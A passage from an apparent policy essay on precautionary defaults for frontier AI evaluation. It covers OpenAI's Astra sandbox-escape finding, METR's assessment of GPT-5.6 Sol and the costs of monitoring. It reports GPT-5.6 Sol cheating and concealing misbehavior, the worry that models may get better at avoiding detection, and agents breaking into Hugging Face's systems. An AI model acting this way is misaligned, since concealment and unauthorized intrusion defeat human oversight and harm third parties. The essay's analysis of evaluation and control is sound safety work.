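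The uncertainty lasted 25 days, until OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control beyond the browser's sandbox. Under "act only if shown unsafe", OpenAI could have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model without the extra controls. This case supports precaution, but one case doesn't show how often such suspicions prove correct. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, leaves open whether the suspicion about that model was correct.

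OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but it still used the same definition of Critical in September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needs an approach that goes beyond the current version.

Another option is to use different evidence. METR had no robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but it concluded that the model did not meet the framework's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which requires something close to fully automated AI research. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

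This reasoning is sound if the model is far from the threshold, because even a rough measurement can then rule out that the model has reached it. It would be much less convincing for a model near the threshold, as Astra was. The evidence was also not fully independent, because the benchmark scores came from OpenAI. In addition, a trend is not enough to determine whether a particular model is an exception to it. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

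METR also noted that if a later model showed much less bad behavior, that result would be hard to interpret on its own, because the model might be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR had found some reassurance in people noticing GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing its misbehavior, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior.

### What precaution costs

The main objection to "act unless shown safe" is that a harmless model may face restrictions just because its test was inconclusive. The restrictions can also reduce safety. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

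Precaution also adds expense and delays training. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the inconclusive result for Astra and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

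The best reply is that the opposite default rewards poor measurement. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. A good test gives a conclusive and correct result for 90% of both the harmless and the dangerous models, while a poor test does so for only 20% of each.

| Default | Test | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models released | All models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
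| Restrict unless shown safe | Good | 95 | 0 | 855 |
| Restrict unless shown safe | Poor | 760 | 0 | 190 |
| Restrict only if shown unsafe | Good | 0 | 5 | 955 |
| Restrict only if shown unsafe | Poor | 0 | 40 | 990 |

The objection is correct that precaution is very burdensome when the test is poor. But a developer who wants to release as many models as possible has a reason to improve the test if an inconclusive verdict blocks release, and to make it worse if an inconclusive verdict permits release. Permitting release also shifts the consequences of poor measurement to people outside the company, who usually can't improve the test.

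The first default gives developers a different temptation, to use a test that declares models safe too easily. The table leaves this out because it counts every conclusive result as correct. Someone other than the developer should therefore help decide what counts as "shown safe". The incentive to improve the test also disappears if nobody knows how to build a better one. In that case, restrictions scaled to the possible harm make more sense than a complete ban.

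Developers can make precaution less disruptive by limiting how long an alarm can stay unresolved before they pause the activity. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary in its research systems, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity may continue during those 30 minutes, so this approach works only if the activity can't do serious damage in that time.

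They can also let a person decide. If OpenAI's monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. If the task comes through OpenAI's API from another company's software, where there may be no user to ask, the task stops.
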